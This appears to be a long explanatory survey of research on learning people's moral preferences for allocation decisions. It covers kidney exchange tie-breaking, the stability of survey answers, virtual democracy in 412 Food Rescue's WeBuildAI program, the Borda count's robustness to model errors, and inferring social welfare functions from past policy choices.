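Freedman measured each recipient's position in the drawn ranking of patient kinds, from 1 (most preferred) to 8 (least preferred). Over 50 simulations, the median of the average rank was 4.06 without priorities, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 3.24 with the random draws. The last result is partly due to the program maximising scores from the same draws that Freedman used to evaluate it. The match rates are more informative. With a single set of scores, patients of the top kind almost always got a match. With random draws, match rates differed less between the eight kinds, and the program still matched about 62% of patients overall.

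Drawing the weights at random gives minority views some influence and unpopular patients a better chance, but the program may treat two identical patients differently because it drew different weights. An ordinary lottery has the same drawback but is much easier to explain to a patient who loses.

The survey also did not show how many people would have wanted a lottery. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people 15 similar comparisons and let them answer that a coin flip should decide. They chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. If people chose it only when two patients seemed equally deserving, splitting those answers evenly between the patients should reproduce the results of a second group of 60 people who had to pick a patient. But the more popular patient in each pair received 77% of the votes after the split, compared with 83% in the second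 group. At least some people must have chosen the coin for another reason, perhaps because they felt that nobody should be making the choice.

Language models would be poor substitutes for respondents on this point. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that several now-superseded models chose to flip a coin much less often than people did.

### Asking the same people again

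A single survey cannot show whether people would give the same answers a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise. The researchers ran the study twice, using different patient traits, and analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

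When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the larger study, this fell to between 86% and 88% for the three pairs designed to be controversial, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair. This measure of consistency can't go below 50%. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, then any two of their answers to the same pair will differ 24% of the time.

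Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On one controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. They also changed their answers more often when the weights fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. This makes a ranking harder to learn, because these close comparisons provide the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

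Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, and models of different people agreed on about 74%. The gap is small partly because each same-person model used only one session's answers and was therefore noisier than the models used to compare different people, which drew on all their sessions. Even a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 88% agreement between sessions.

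A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that people change their answers. It analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. The patients differed in up to eight traits, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when some traits favoured one patient and some the other.

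Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's answers and tested it on unseen answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after the session used for training. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a measure of consistency to models of a whole group, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

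Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the steadier participants gradually relied more on the trait that mattered most to them. We can't tell from their choices alone whether they had worked out what they believed, in which case a designer should use their later answers, or had grown tired, in which case the earlier ones are better.

Random changes of mind matter less for a ranking that pools hundreds of people, because they partly cancel out. But if many people shifted in the same direction, the order of two closely ranked kinds of patient could reverse. Freedman and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so their data cannot rule out such a shift.

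### Whether a score captures the reasoning

Scoring models usually compute a weighted sum of a patient's traits. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews that explored whether people think this way. In 2024, 20 members of the US public were interviewed while they chose between patients. Many described weighing traits or awarding points, but ten used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it approached five years, because they understood that patients on dialysis were then at greater risk of dying. Traits also interacted. For example, someone counted children only if they were young. Four people changed their opinions during the interview.

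Suppose someone cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many. A weighted sum adds as much for a second child as for the first, so a weight large enough to capture this person's preference for parents will also make the model wrongly favour a parent of two over a parent of one. The survey by Freedman and colleagues could not have revealed a problem like this, because each trait had only two values.

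*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can learn such rules. The model converts each trait into points, using a curve that can bend or jump and can depend on one other trait, and then compares the totals. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues tested it on the answers Boerstler and colleagues had collected, with a separate model for each person.

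| Model | Accuracy, smaller study | Accuracy, larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |
| Model with learned rules | 90% | 90% |

The low Bradley-Terry figure in the larger study is weak evidence against weighted sums, because logistic regression also uses a weighted sum and came within a percentage point of the new model. A weighted sum predicts answers to surveys like these about as well as anything the researchers tried.

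The new model's advantage is that it shows how people may have reached their answers. In its account of one participant's answers, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and the years a patient stood to gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns, though it was nearly as accurate for this person (76%, compared with 78% for the new model). Most of the survey's pairs were random combinations of traits, so a model could be accurate overall and still err on a particular kind of case. If an exchange using that model served many patients of that kind, it would repeat the error for each of them.

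A model can predict every choice people make without representing their reasons. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because they feared it would damage the new kidney, while others thought people should answer for their past behaviour. If a patient has successfully completed treatment for alcohol addiction, the first reason becomes much weaker, but the second may not. The fitted score for frequent drinking combines both reasons, so it would still penalise the patient by the same amount.

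### Who should decide what breaks a tie

One objection is that the public should not decide which traits matter. Respondents may not know the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission, and they may undervalue the old or be prejudiced against people who drink. Several interviewees had similar worries. Some opposed using age because it would be discriminatory, and others opposed using criminal records because the justice system is biased. Leaving a trait out of the survey, as the researchers did with race, keeps it from affecting the scores directly, but a remaining trait can still act as a proxy for it.

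Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other stakeholders to take part, and they wanted whoever makes the judgements to have access to expert advice. They also pointed out that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

The usual reply to the objection is that every way of breaking a tie involves some judgement. A committee's weights express the committee's values, and giving priority to whoever has waited longest assumes that waiting strengthens a patient's claim. US organ policy already relies to some extent on people's comparisons. According to *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), policymakers have used the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights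 from pairwise comparisons. The paper warns that people can answer strategically under the current approach and that a badly designed survey can distort a community's values.

The reply is right that no tie-break is neutral, and this is a good reason not to leave the choice to arbitrary details of a program. But it does not show that personal traits should break ties. A lottery also rests on a judgement, namely that patients who could benefit have an equal claim whatever their age or habits, and it requires nobody to rank them. Freedman and colleagues asked people which traits should count and then made them choose between patients, so respondents could not support a lottery. People often chose a coin flip when McElfresh and colleagues offered one, so an exchange that wants to follow public values should ask people about a lottery before asking them to compare patients by traits such as age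 and drinking.

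## Food donations allocated by models of stakeholders

The first kidney survey pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores. A program can instead build a separate model of each person from questions they answer once. When a new case comes up, even one nobody anticipated, the program calculates how each model ranks the options and counts those rankings as ballots. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*.

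### A first version with 1.3 million voters

Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned 18.3 million of these answers into a voting system. They described each group by 23 features, such as the number of pregnant women or dogs in it and whether it was crossing legally. For each visitor *i*, they fitted a list of weights β, one per feature, so that

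$$\Pr(x \text{ preferred to } z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where *x* and *z* are the features of the two options and Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, except that an option's score is now a weighted sum of its features, so the model can rank options the visitor never saw.

A car can't run 1.3 million models in time during an emergency, so the researchers averaged the models' weights into a single model. They proved that the choice of voting rule then makes little difference. When this model generates rankings, any ranking that places the higher-scoring of two options first is at least as likely as the same ranking with those two swapped. All the common voting rules therefore rank the highest-scoring option first or tied for first.

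Averaging the weights can give some people more influence than others. Suppose nine voters have a weight of 1 on some feature, and a tenth has a weight of −10 because her answers were much more consistent. The average is −0.1, so the tenth voter's preference wins, although it would have lost a vote nine to one. Such cases seem uncommon. The averaged model chose the same option as a Borda count of the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten.

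These tests compare the averaged model with the individual models, not with people. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen together, and each had answered only about 14 questions. In a test with 20 simulated voters and five options, the models produced the right winner 84% of the time when each was fitted to 30 answers.

### The people behind the food models

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh charity that passes on food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. A dispatcher on its staff chooses an organisation to receive each donation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. In 2018 each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors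 are often in wealthier areas, so it can leave out the places with the greatest need.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building an allocation program with the charity's stakeholders. They built 23 models: three for staff, eight for employees of recipient organisations, six for donors and six for volunteers. One model represented a couple who took part together. The three staff members were the only ones who oversaw matching, and the other participants had answered an email from the charity. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who filled in a demographic survey had a university degree.

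The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. These employees may know their clients well, but they also have their own interest in which organisation gets the food.

### Learned models and written rules

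Participants first made 40 to 50 choices, each between two imaginary recipients. The recipients differed in travel time, number of clients, how recently and how often they had received donations, and the poverty, income and access to fresh food in their area. The type of food also varied. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, as in the Moral Machine system. In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, tried them on a few cases and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their learned models.

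The 15 people who stayed to the end had to pick which model represented them better, the learned model or the rule they had written. Fourteen of them answered 50 new questions to test the models. A researcher showed participants both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through the cases in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

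*WeBuildAI* reports that, for the 14 people who answered the new questions, the learned models were right 83% of the time on average and the written rules 78%. The test favoured the learned models, which had been fitted to the same kind of question and were often more recent. Even so, the written rules did better for three of the five volunteers. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

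Some people who preferred their written rules objected to patterns in the learned model, such as giving ever more credit to larger organisations. One employee of a recipient organisation chose his written rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

The same person also expressed different priorities under the two methods. When one staff member compared pairs of recipients, she thought of real organisations and focused on practical matters such as travel time, but she gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules. She finally chose the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. A designer who had used only one method would have recorded only one set of priorities and had no reason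 to suspect that the other existed.

### How much each group's vote counts

For every donation, each of the 23 models ranks all eligible organisations, and the program combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points for higher places. It shows the top twelve to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice. It also shows the average rank each stakeholder group gave each organisation.

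All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. The researchers averaged the weights people suggested and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

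Participants gave staff the most weight because staff run the service and know all of it. Everyone, including the donors themselves, gave donors little weight, since a donor's part ends when the food leaves the building. One staff member's model therefore counts about five times as much as the model of someone from a recipient organisation.

In a small example of the effect of such weights, three organisations, X, Y and Z, could receive a donation. Donors rank them X, Y, Z, recipients rank them Z, Y, X, and staff rank them Y, X, Z. First place earns three points, second place two and third place one.

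| Organisation | Points with equal weights | Points if recipients count four times |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 |
| Y | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 8 + 3 = 13 |
| Z | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 |

With equal weights, Y wins because nobody ranks it last. Z wins only when recipients count more than three times as much as each of the other groups. Recipients hold a majority of the votes once they count more than twice as much, but below three times, Y's support from the other two groups outweighs the recipients' preference for Z. With the charity's actual weights, Y would win by so much that the volunteers could not change the result however they ranked the three.

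In practice the weights may matter less than this example suggests. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reanalysed the choices from the food study and found that participants differed mainly in the strength of their preferences, not the direction. If people mostly rank the options the same way, shifting votes between them changes few decisions. Some disagreement remained, however, as staff put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on the other factors, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights, which they call a question of governance.

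The Borda count can also reward false ballots. For example, the representative of a large food pantry could gain by exaggerating how much size matters, because the pantry is large in every decision. Lee and colleagues underestimate this kind of lie when they consider the count virtually impossible to exploit here because one model affects many decisions that its owner can't foresee. Still, one person has only about three votes in 100 and could not gain much. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a method that removes the incentive to lie. For each case, the program picks one person at random, with odds fixed in advance, and follows that person's model. In the food data, this would have lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit.

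### Why the Borda count tolerates prediction errors

A model will sometimes rank options differently from the person it represents. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would still give the result that people's true rankings would have given. They assumed that each model's ranking σ is a distorted copy of the person's true ranking σ*, with probability

$$\Pr(\sigma\mid\sigma^{*})\ \propto\ \varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^{*})}$$

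where *d* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0 the model is almost always right, and at 1 its ranking is random. Two options that are neighbours in the true ranking keep their order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 80% if φ is 0.25.

They proved that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart in the true rankings, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The proof shows that large errors are rare. Suppose A's true average score is 2*s* points above B's. For B to overtake A, errors must lower A's average by at least *s* or raise B's by at least *s*. With *n* voters, that is a total of at least *ns* places across all the rankings.

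The probability that a single model places an option *s* or more places too high is at most φ^*s*/(1 − φ), and the same limit applies to placing it too low. If φ is 0.5, the chance of an error of ten or more places in a given direction is at most 1 in 512. Because the models err independently, the probabilities of their errors multiply. There are many ways to divide *ns* misplaced steps among *n* voters, but if *s* is large enough, the number of ways grows more slowly than the probability of each one shrinks.

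Rules that follow the majority on each pair of options lack this protection, because they ignore how far apart two options are in a person's ranking. Suppose 100 people rank 40 organisations, with 55 people putting P first and Q second, and the other 45 putting Q first and P last. P beats Q by 55 votes to 45. If the models order neighbouring options correctly 80% of the time, only about 44 of the 55 models still put P ahead. The other 45 almost never wrongly put P ahead, because that would mean moving it up 39 places. Q therefore wins by about 56 to 44, and adding more voters makes this wrong result more certain.

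Q wins under the Borda count both before and after the errors, by 3,945 points to 2,245 in the true rankings. The Borda count is therefore robust to these errors, but someone who thinks P should win because most people prefer it will consider the result wrong in both cases.

The theorem requires the models to err independently. If they all lack the same relevant fact, they will tend to err in the same direction, and adding voters won't help. The charity also has few voters, and three of them hold almost half of the votes. Independent errors average out about as well under the charity's weights as they would with 12 equal voters. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food models at about 90%, above the 83% average in the later test. The theorem holds for any accuracy above 50%, but less accurate models need a larger gap between two options.

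A more recent simulation also suggests that the voting rule affects how much errors matter. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimated the votes of people who had abstained, in 363 scenarios based on participatory budgeting and national elections. Inaccurate estimates did not significantly change the results of what the paper calls fair voting methods, which were more robust than majority voting.

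### Simulated donations and participants' reactions

Lee and colleagues tested the finished program on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 by comparing its first choices with what dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations per organisation | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share received by the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
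| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The program spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers did and sent more of them to poor areas, without longer drives. Voting was not needed for the even spread alone, since choosing an organisation at random gave a Gini coefficient of 0.32. The models mattered for sending more donations to poor areas, which both the dispatchers and random choice served only in rough proportion to those areas' share of the listed organisations.

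The simulation did not include a simple formula as a baseline. All the groups ranked distance among their top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need, so a formula combining distance, poverty and the time since the last donation might have done about as well. The researchers excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but in practice an organisation might still have refused a donation, or no volunteer might have been willing to make the trip. Willing volunteers are also spread unevenly, and according to *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025), earlier algorithms for food rescue led to severe geographical disparities in outcomes.

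In interviews, all participants said that including several groups made the program and the charity seem fairer. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, in some cases because they had discovered how hard the decisions were. The volunteers' models varied widely, although staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives. One staff member suspected that she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained.

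Seeing other people's models didn't always increase trust. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. The interviews covered only people who had volunteered for the project and spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he considered the program fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it, a reason outsiders couldn't share.

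### Whether a model can consent for a person

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that political legitimacy rests on informed consent, so even a perfect prediction of someone's vote is not equivalent to that person voting. Voters choose how to express their preferences, whereas an AI system infers those preferences in ways they may not understand, and people can't commit to something they don't understand.

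People may also change their minds when they see a new case. A dispatcher might know that the cooks at one shelter bake pies with peaches, but the models have no feature for this. People's answers can change even when the facts are the same, as the repeated kidney surveys showed. A model fitted in March will still vote in August based on the person's views in March.

The food project's design is a good reply to the first worry. Its models are weighted sums or point systems, not black boxes, and participants saw graphs of them and examples of their mistakes before choosing one. Choosing a model this way resembles giving written instructions to a proxy, which people commonly accept as a form of consent. But only 15 people went through this step. The program also used models of eight people who left the study early and never approved their models. If the votes were divided as described, these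 eight models had about a fifth of the votes.

The case that participants consented is weaker for the Moral Machine system. The website's original purpose was to study how people make ethical decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues only later realised that its data could also be used to automate those decisions. Visitors who answered 13 dilemmas out of curiosity had not agreed to be represented in an automated system. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, point out that people must know they are taking part in something for it to count as participation.

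Participants who changed their minds could retrain their models, and Lee and colleagues considered letting people update them at any time. The dispatcher can also overrule the program when a case has a feature the models don't account for, and nearly all the participants wanted a person to make the final decision. Human override helps prevent bad allocations, but it does less to protect anyone's consent, because the dispatcher works for the group that already has the most votes.

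Another reply is that without the models, a dispatcher would decide alone, because the stakeholders couldn't realistically meet to discuss each of 100 donations a day. This is a strong argument for using models as advice in small, frequent decisions, but a much weaker one for rare and important decisions, when there is time to ask people. Tacchetti and colleagues add that systems trained on votes offer only a limited version of democracy, because they leave out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

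Research since 2024 has extended the idea to language models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes models trained on Brazilian volunteers' choices between policy proposals. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of people gave more accurate estimates of the population's preferences than the sample alone. This supports using such models to improve opinion polls, which can be accurate without anyone's consent. As *One Person, One Bot* (2025) notes, the work is still far from creating digital twins that represent people politically.

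*RescueLens* (2025) describes a tool that 412 Food Rescue, which now operates in more than 25 US cities, has used since May 2025 to process volunteers' comments on their trips. A language model sorts the comments into seven categories. Each month the tool also sends staff suggested corrections to directions and a ranked list of donors and recipients. It processed more than 600 comments in its first months. The tool doesn't give volunteers a vote, but unlike a model fitted to their old answers, it can pass on what they learned on a recent trip.

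## Inferring a welfare function from past decisions

Lee and colleagues asked people how much each group's vote should count, and Zheng and colleagues wrote a welfare formula for their tax planner to maximise. The inverse problem is to find the welfare function under which a policy maker's past choices would be the best ones. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of US health officials who closed and reopened schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people but hurt students and parents, so each decision was evidence of how officials weighed these groups' interests. An analyst who recovered the officials' welfare function could use it to understand their priorities or to imitate their decisions in new cases.

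### One number for attitudes to inequality

Pardeshi and colleagues look for the answer among weighted power means. If a policy gives person *i* a benefit of *u*, and *w* is that person's weight, the policy's score is

$$M(u;w,p)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\qquad\text{and, for } p=0,\qquad M=\prod_{i=1}^{d} u_i^{\,w_i}$$

All benefits are positive, and the weights of the *d* people add up to 1. With equal weights, *p* = 1 ranks policies by the sum of the benefits and *p* = 0 by their product. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the benefit of the worst-off person. Values of *p* above 1 favour unequal outcomes. Earlier theorems show that only this family meets a few conditions, for example that changing the unit of measurement must not change the ranking.

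Suppose policy A gives two people 1 and 9, policy B gives them 4 each, and both people have equal weight.

| *p* | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | B |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4 | B |
| Towards −∞ | Towards 1 | 4 | B |

At *p* = 1/2, the score is the square of the average square root. The square roots are 1 and 3 under A and 2 and 2 under B, so both average 2 and the policies tie. A decision maker who picks A must therefore have a *p* above 1/2, and one who picks B a *p* below it. Further choices narrow the range. Someone who picks B over A, but A over a policy that gives each person 3, has a *p* between 0 and 1/2. A choice between A and a policy that gives each person 3.5 would then split that range at about 0.26.

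With more people, a choice can be harder to interpret. Suppose one policy gives three people 1, 5 and 6, and another gives them 2, 3 and 7. The policies have the same sum and the same sum of squares, so they tie at *p* = 1 and *p* = 2. The first is better between those values and the second is better everywhere else. Someone who picks the second policy might care a lot about the worst off, who gets 2 instead of 1, or a lot about the best off, who gets 7 instead of 6.

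### How many decisions it takes

The theorems cover two kinds of data. In one, the decision maker gives every policy a welfare score. In the other, the analyst sees only which of two policies the decision maker preferred, which is closer to what a historical record contains. The table shows how fast the sufficient number of examples grows with the number of people, *d*.

| Data | Weights known | Weights unknown |
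|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | Does not grow | *d* log *d* |
| Choices between pairs | log *d* | *d* log *d* |
| Choices, each wrong with probability ρ | log *d* / (1 − 2ρ)² | *d* log *d* / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Choices with more errors in close cases | Does not grow | *d* log *d* |

If a quarter of the recorded choices are wrong, the formula in the third row requires four times as many examples as it would without errors, and if 40% are wrong, 25 times as many. The last row uses a curve like the Bradley-Terry model's, in which errors become rarer as the gap between the logarithms of the two scores grows. The theorem behind this row measures error by the probability the fitted model gave to the recorded choices, not by how many choices it predicted wrongly, so the row isn't directly comparable with the two above it. The formulas in the first and last rows also depend on the ranges of possible benefits.

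The analyst needs a manageable number of decisions because a single value of *p* has to explain all of them. For a given policy, the score never falls as *p* rises. If the decision maker scores A at 4, *p* must be 1/2, because any other value would give a score that is too low or too high. One exact score would be enough to find *p*, and the analyst needs more only because scores contain errors.

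With *d* people, a choice between two policies can flip at most 2*d* − 1 times as *p* moves along the line. Twenty choices therefore divide the line into at most 20(2*d* − 1) + 1 intervals, and all values of *p* within an interval predict the same twenty answers. For 18 people, that makes at most 701 patterns of answers, out of more than a million that twenty choices could produce. A family of welfare functions that can reproduce so few patterns is unlikely to fit a long record by luck. Doubling the number of people roughly doubles the number of patterns the family can reproduce, while adding a single choice doubles the number of possible records, so the number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of *d*.

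If the analyst also has to infer each person's weight, there are about as many unknowns as people. Going from 18 people to 18 million then multiplies the data required by nearly six million, compared with about five when the weights are known.

These results are more useful for showing how the number of choices needed grows than for estimating the number itself. For 18 people with known weights and no recording errors, the theorem requires about four million choices to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate within ten percentage points of the best possible. Worst-case guarantees are usually very loose, so an analyst would hope to need far fewer.

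### A test with a planted answer

To test the method, Pardeshi and colleagues used models of 18 stakeholders from the food donation project, which gave each stakeholder's benefit from sending a donation to any of hundreds of organisations. They then chose a *p* and a random set of weights, computed the welfare scores, added noise and checked whether an algorithm could recover the *p* and the weights. The algorithm tried 71 values of *p* between −3.5 and 3.5 and searched for the best weights at each one.

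With welfare scores, the planted *p* was 2.72, and the estimates got closer to it with more data and less noise. This value is odd for a food charity because it treats benefits of 1 and 9 as nearly as good as 7 each. With choices between pairs, the planted value was −1.62, at which 1 and 9 are only about as good as 1.5 each. Here the algorithm predicted choices well and recovered the weights better as the data improved, but its estimates of *p* varied more. The researchers suspect that predictions change less with *p* when *p* is negative. If so, an analyst may be able to predict an egalitarian decision maker's choices without knowing exactly how egalitarian they are.

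In further simulations with invented benefits and known weights, the algorithm predicted more than 93% of choices correctly on average, although only about 71% of its training examples were labelled correctly. So the method works well despite random errors when a power mean generated the decisions. None of the experiments used the charity's actual decisions, and nobody knows whether any value of *p* describes them. Pardeshi and colleagues also warn that the method could require too much computation for a whole country.

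### Measuring and comparing benefits

The method needs to know how much each person gained, on a scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose both people in the first example already had 1 unit, and the analyst records their totals under each policy instead of their gains. Policy A's values become 2 and 10, and policy B's become 5 and 5. The parameter value at which the policies tie then falls from 1/2 to about 0.35, so the same choice supports a different conclusion about the decision maker.

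The inference also depends on how the two people's numbers are scaled relative to each other. If the second person's numbers should all be half as large, A gives 1 and 4.5, and B gives 4 and 2. B then has both the larger sum and the larger product, so choosing it is no longer evidence of a special concern for equality.

Layard and Oparina (2026) defend such comparisons in *What is the public's social welfare function?* They measure welfare by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. When people answer twice, their answers differ by similar amounts at all points on the scale, which Layard and Oparina take as a sign that the points are evenly spaced. They also argue that different people's answers must be largely comparable, because otherwise life satisfaction could not correlate substantially with people's circumstances and behaviour. This second argument is stronger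 for large groups than for individuals, because random differences in how people use the scale average out over thousands of people. However, a group that habitually gives lower numbers would still look worse off than it is.

Layard and Oparina also estimated the public's welfare function directly, in a survey of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. They asked respondents to suppose that raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 is worth 100, and to say how much a one-point rise from a higher level is worth. The median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49. Their formula ranks outcomes as an equally weighted power mean does, and their main estimate corresponds to a *p* of 0.52. If that value held all the way down the scale, the public would be almost indifferent between leaving two people at 1 and 9 and leaving both at 4.

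The estimate is less certain than its small margin of error suggests. Reasonable changes to the analysis move *p* between 0.38 and 0.61, enough to reverse the choice between A and B. Respondents who said the questions made complete sense had a *p* of 0.39, while the 21% who said they made no sense at all had a *p* of 1.10, mostly because they tended to value every step equally. The estimate depends even more on the form of the question. Cooper and colleagues had offered 300 UK adults gambles over life satisfaction. On Layard and Oparina's reading of those results, if moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and about 13, compared with more than 50 in their own survey.

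### Inconsistent decision makers and mixed groups

The noise models allow for mistakes, especially when two policies are nearly equally good, but they assume that *p* and the weights stay the same. That assumption can fail when a public agency's record contains the decisions of several officials. Suppose one official always picks A because it has the larger total, another always picks B because it is better for the worst off, and each makes half of the decisions. The best fit is a *p* of 1/2, at which A and B are tied and every choice is a coin toss, even though each official consistently prefers one policy.

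If the analyst knows who made each decision, the obvious remedy is to fit each person's decisions separately and then group people who agree. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this for sequences of actions. Its algorithm learns a shared score for each value, such as safety, from judgments about which of two sequences better serves that value. It uses people's overall preferences between sequences to sort them into groups, each with its own weights on those scores.

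A good solution predicts each group's choices accurately without creating groups that barely differ. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated societies, running it ten times on each. The first contained 15 firefighters with five ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The algorithm found four groups in eight runs and five in the other two, and predicted about 97% of individual preferences. The second contained 28 agents with 14 ways of weighing a car's progress, safety and comfort. The algorithm used only four to six groups but still predicted about 91% of preferences.

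A few groups can therefore summarise many sets of values fairly well. But the simulated agents added up weighted values exactly as the algorithm assumes, and they agreed on what each value means. People who all want food donations to be fair may disagree about whether fairness means giving every area the same amount or giving poorer areas more. Different weights on a shared definition of fairness cannot represent that disagreement.

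### Prejudice, law and limited options

An official might pick A over B because they favour the second person, who gets 9 under A. If that person has more than about 63% of the weight, A wins even at *p* = 0. An analyst who assumes equal weights would conclude that *p* is above 1/2 and mistake the favouritism for a concern with total benefit. Letting the weights vary can reveal the favouritism, but requires far more data.

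Pardeshi and colleagues say that restricting the search to power means reduces the risk of imitating a badly fitted model. The restriction does not stop the weights from reproducing the decision maker's prejudice. An accurate result that exposes this prejudice is useful if the aim is to understand the decision maker, but harmful if the aim is to imitate them.

Laws and budgets cause a different problem by restricting the options an official can choose. If the law guaranteed everyone at least 3 units, the official could not have chosen A, so we can't infer anything about *p* from the choice of B. An analyst can leave out forbidden or unaffordable options, but records often list only what an agency did, not what else it could have done.

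### The values implied by a cash programme

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies the inverse approach to PROGRESA, a program the Mexican government started in 1997. PROGRESA paid poor households about $20 a month on average and ranked them by a poverty score. The paper examines whether the program ranked some households higher because they would benefit more or because the policy gave their welfare more weight. It infers the weight that the ranking implied for each kind of household, rather than estimating *p*.

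Suppose a payment would raise one household's welfare by 3 and another's by 1. A policy that puts the first household ahead could be giving it as little as just over a third of the other's weight. The researchers estimated the programme's effects on consumption, children's health and school attendance for different households, using an experiment in which 320 villages, chosen at random, joined in 1998 and another 186 joined in 2000. They then searched for the weights that best explained the ranking. They had to assume that some details, such as the number of men aged 55 or over in a household, affect how much it benefits but not how much weight the policy gives it.

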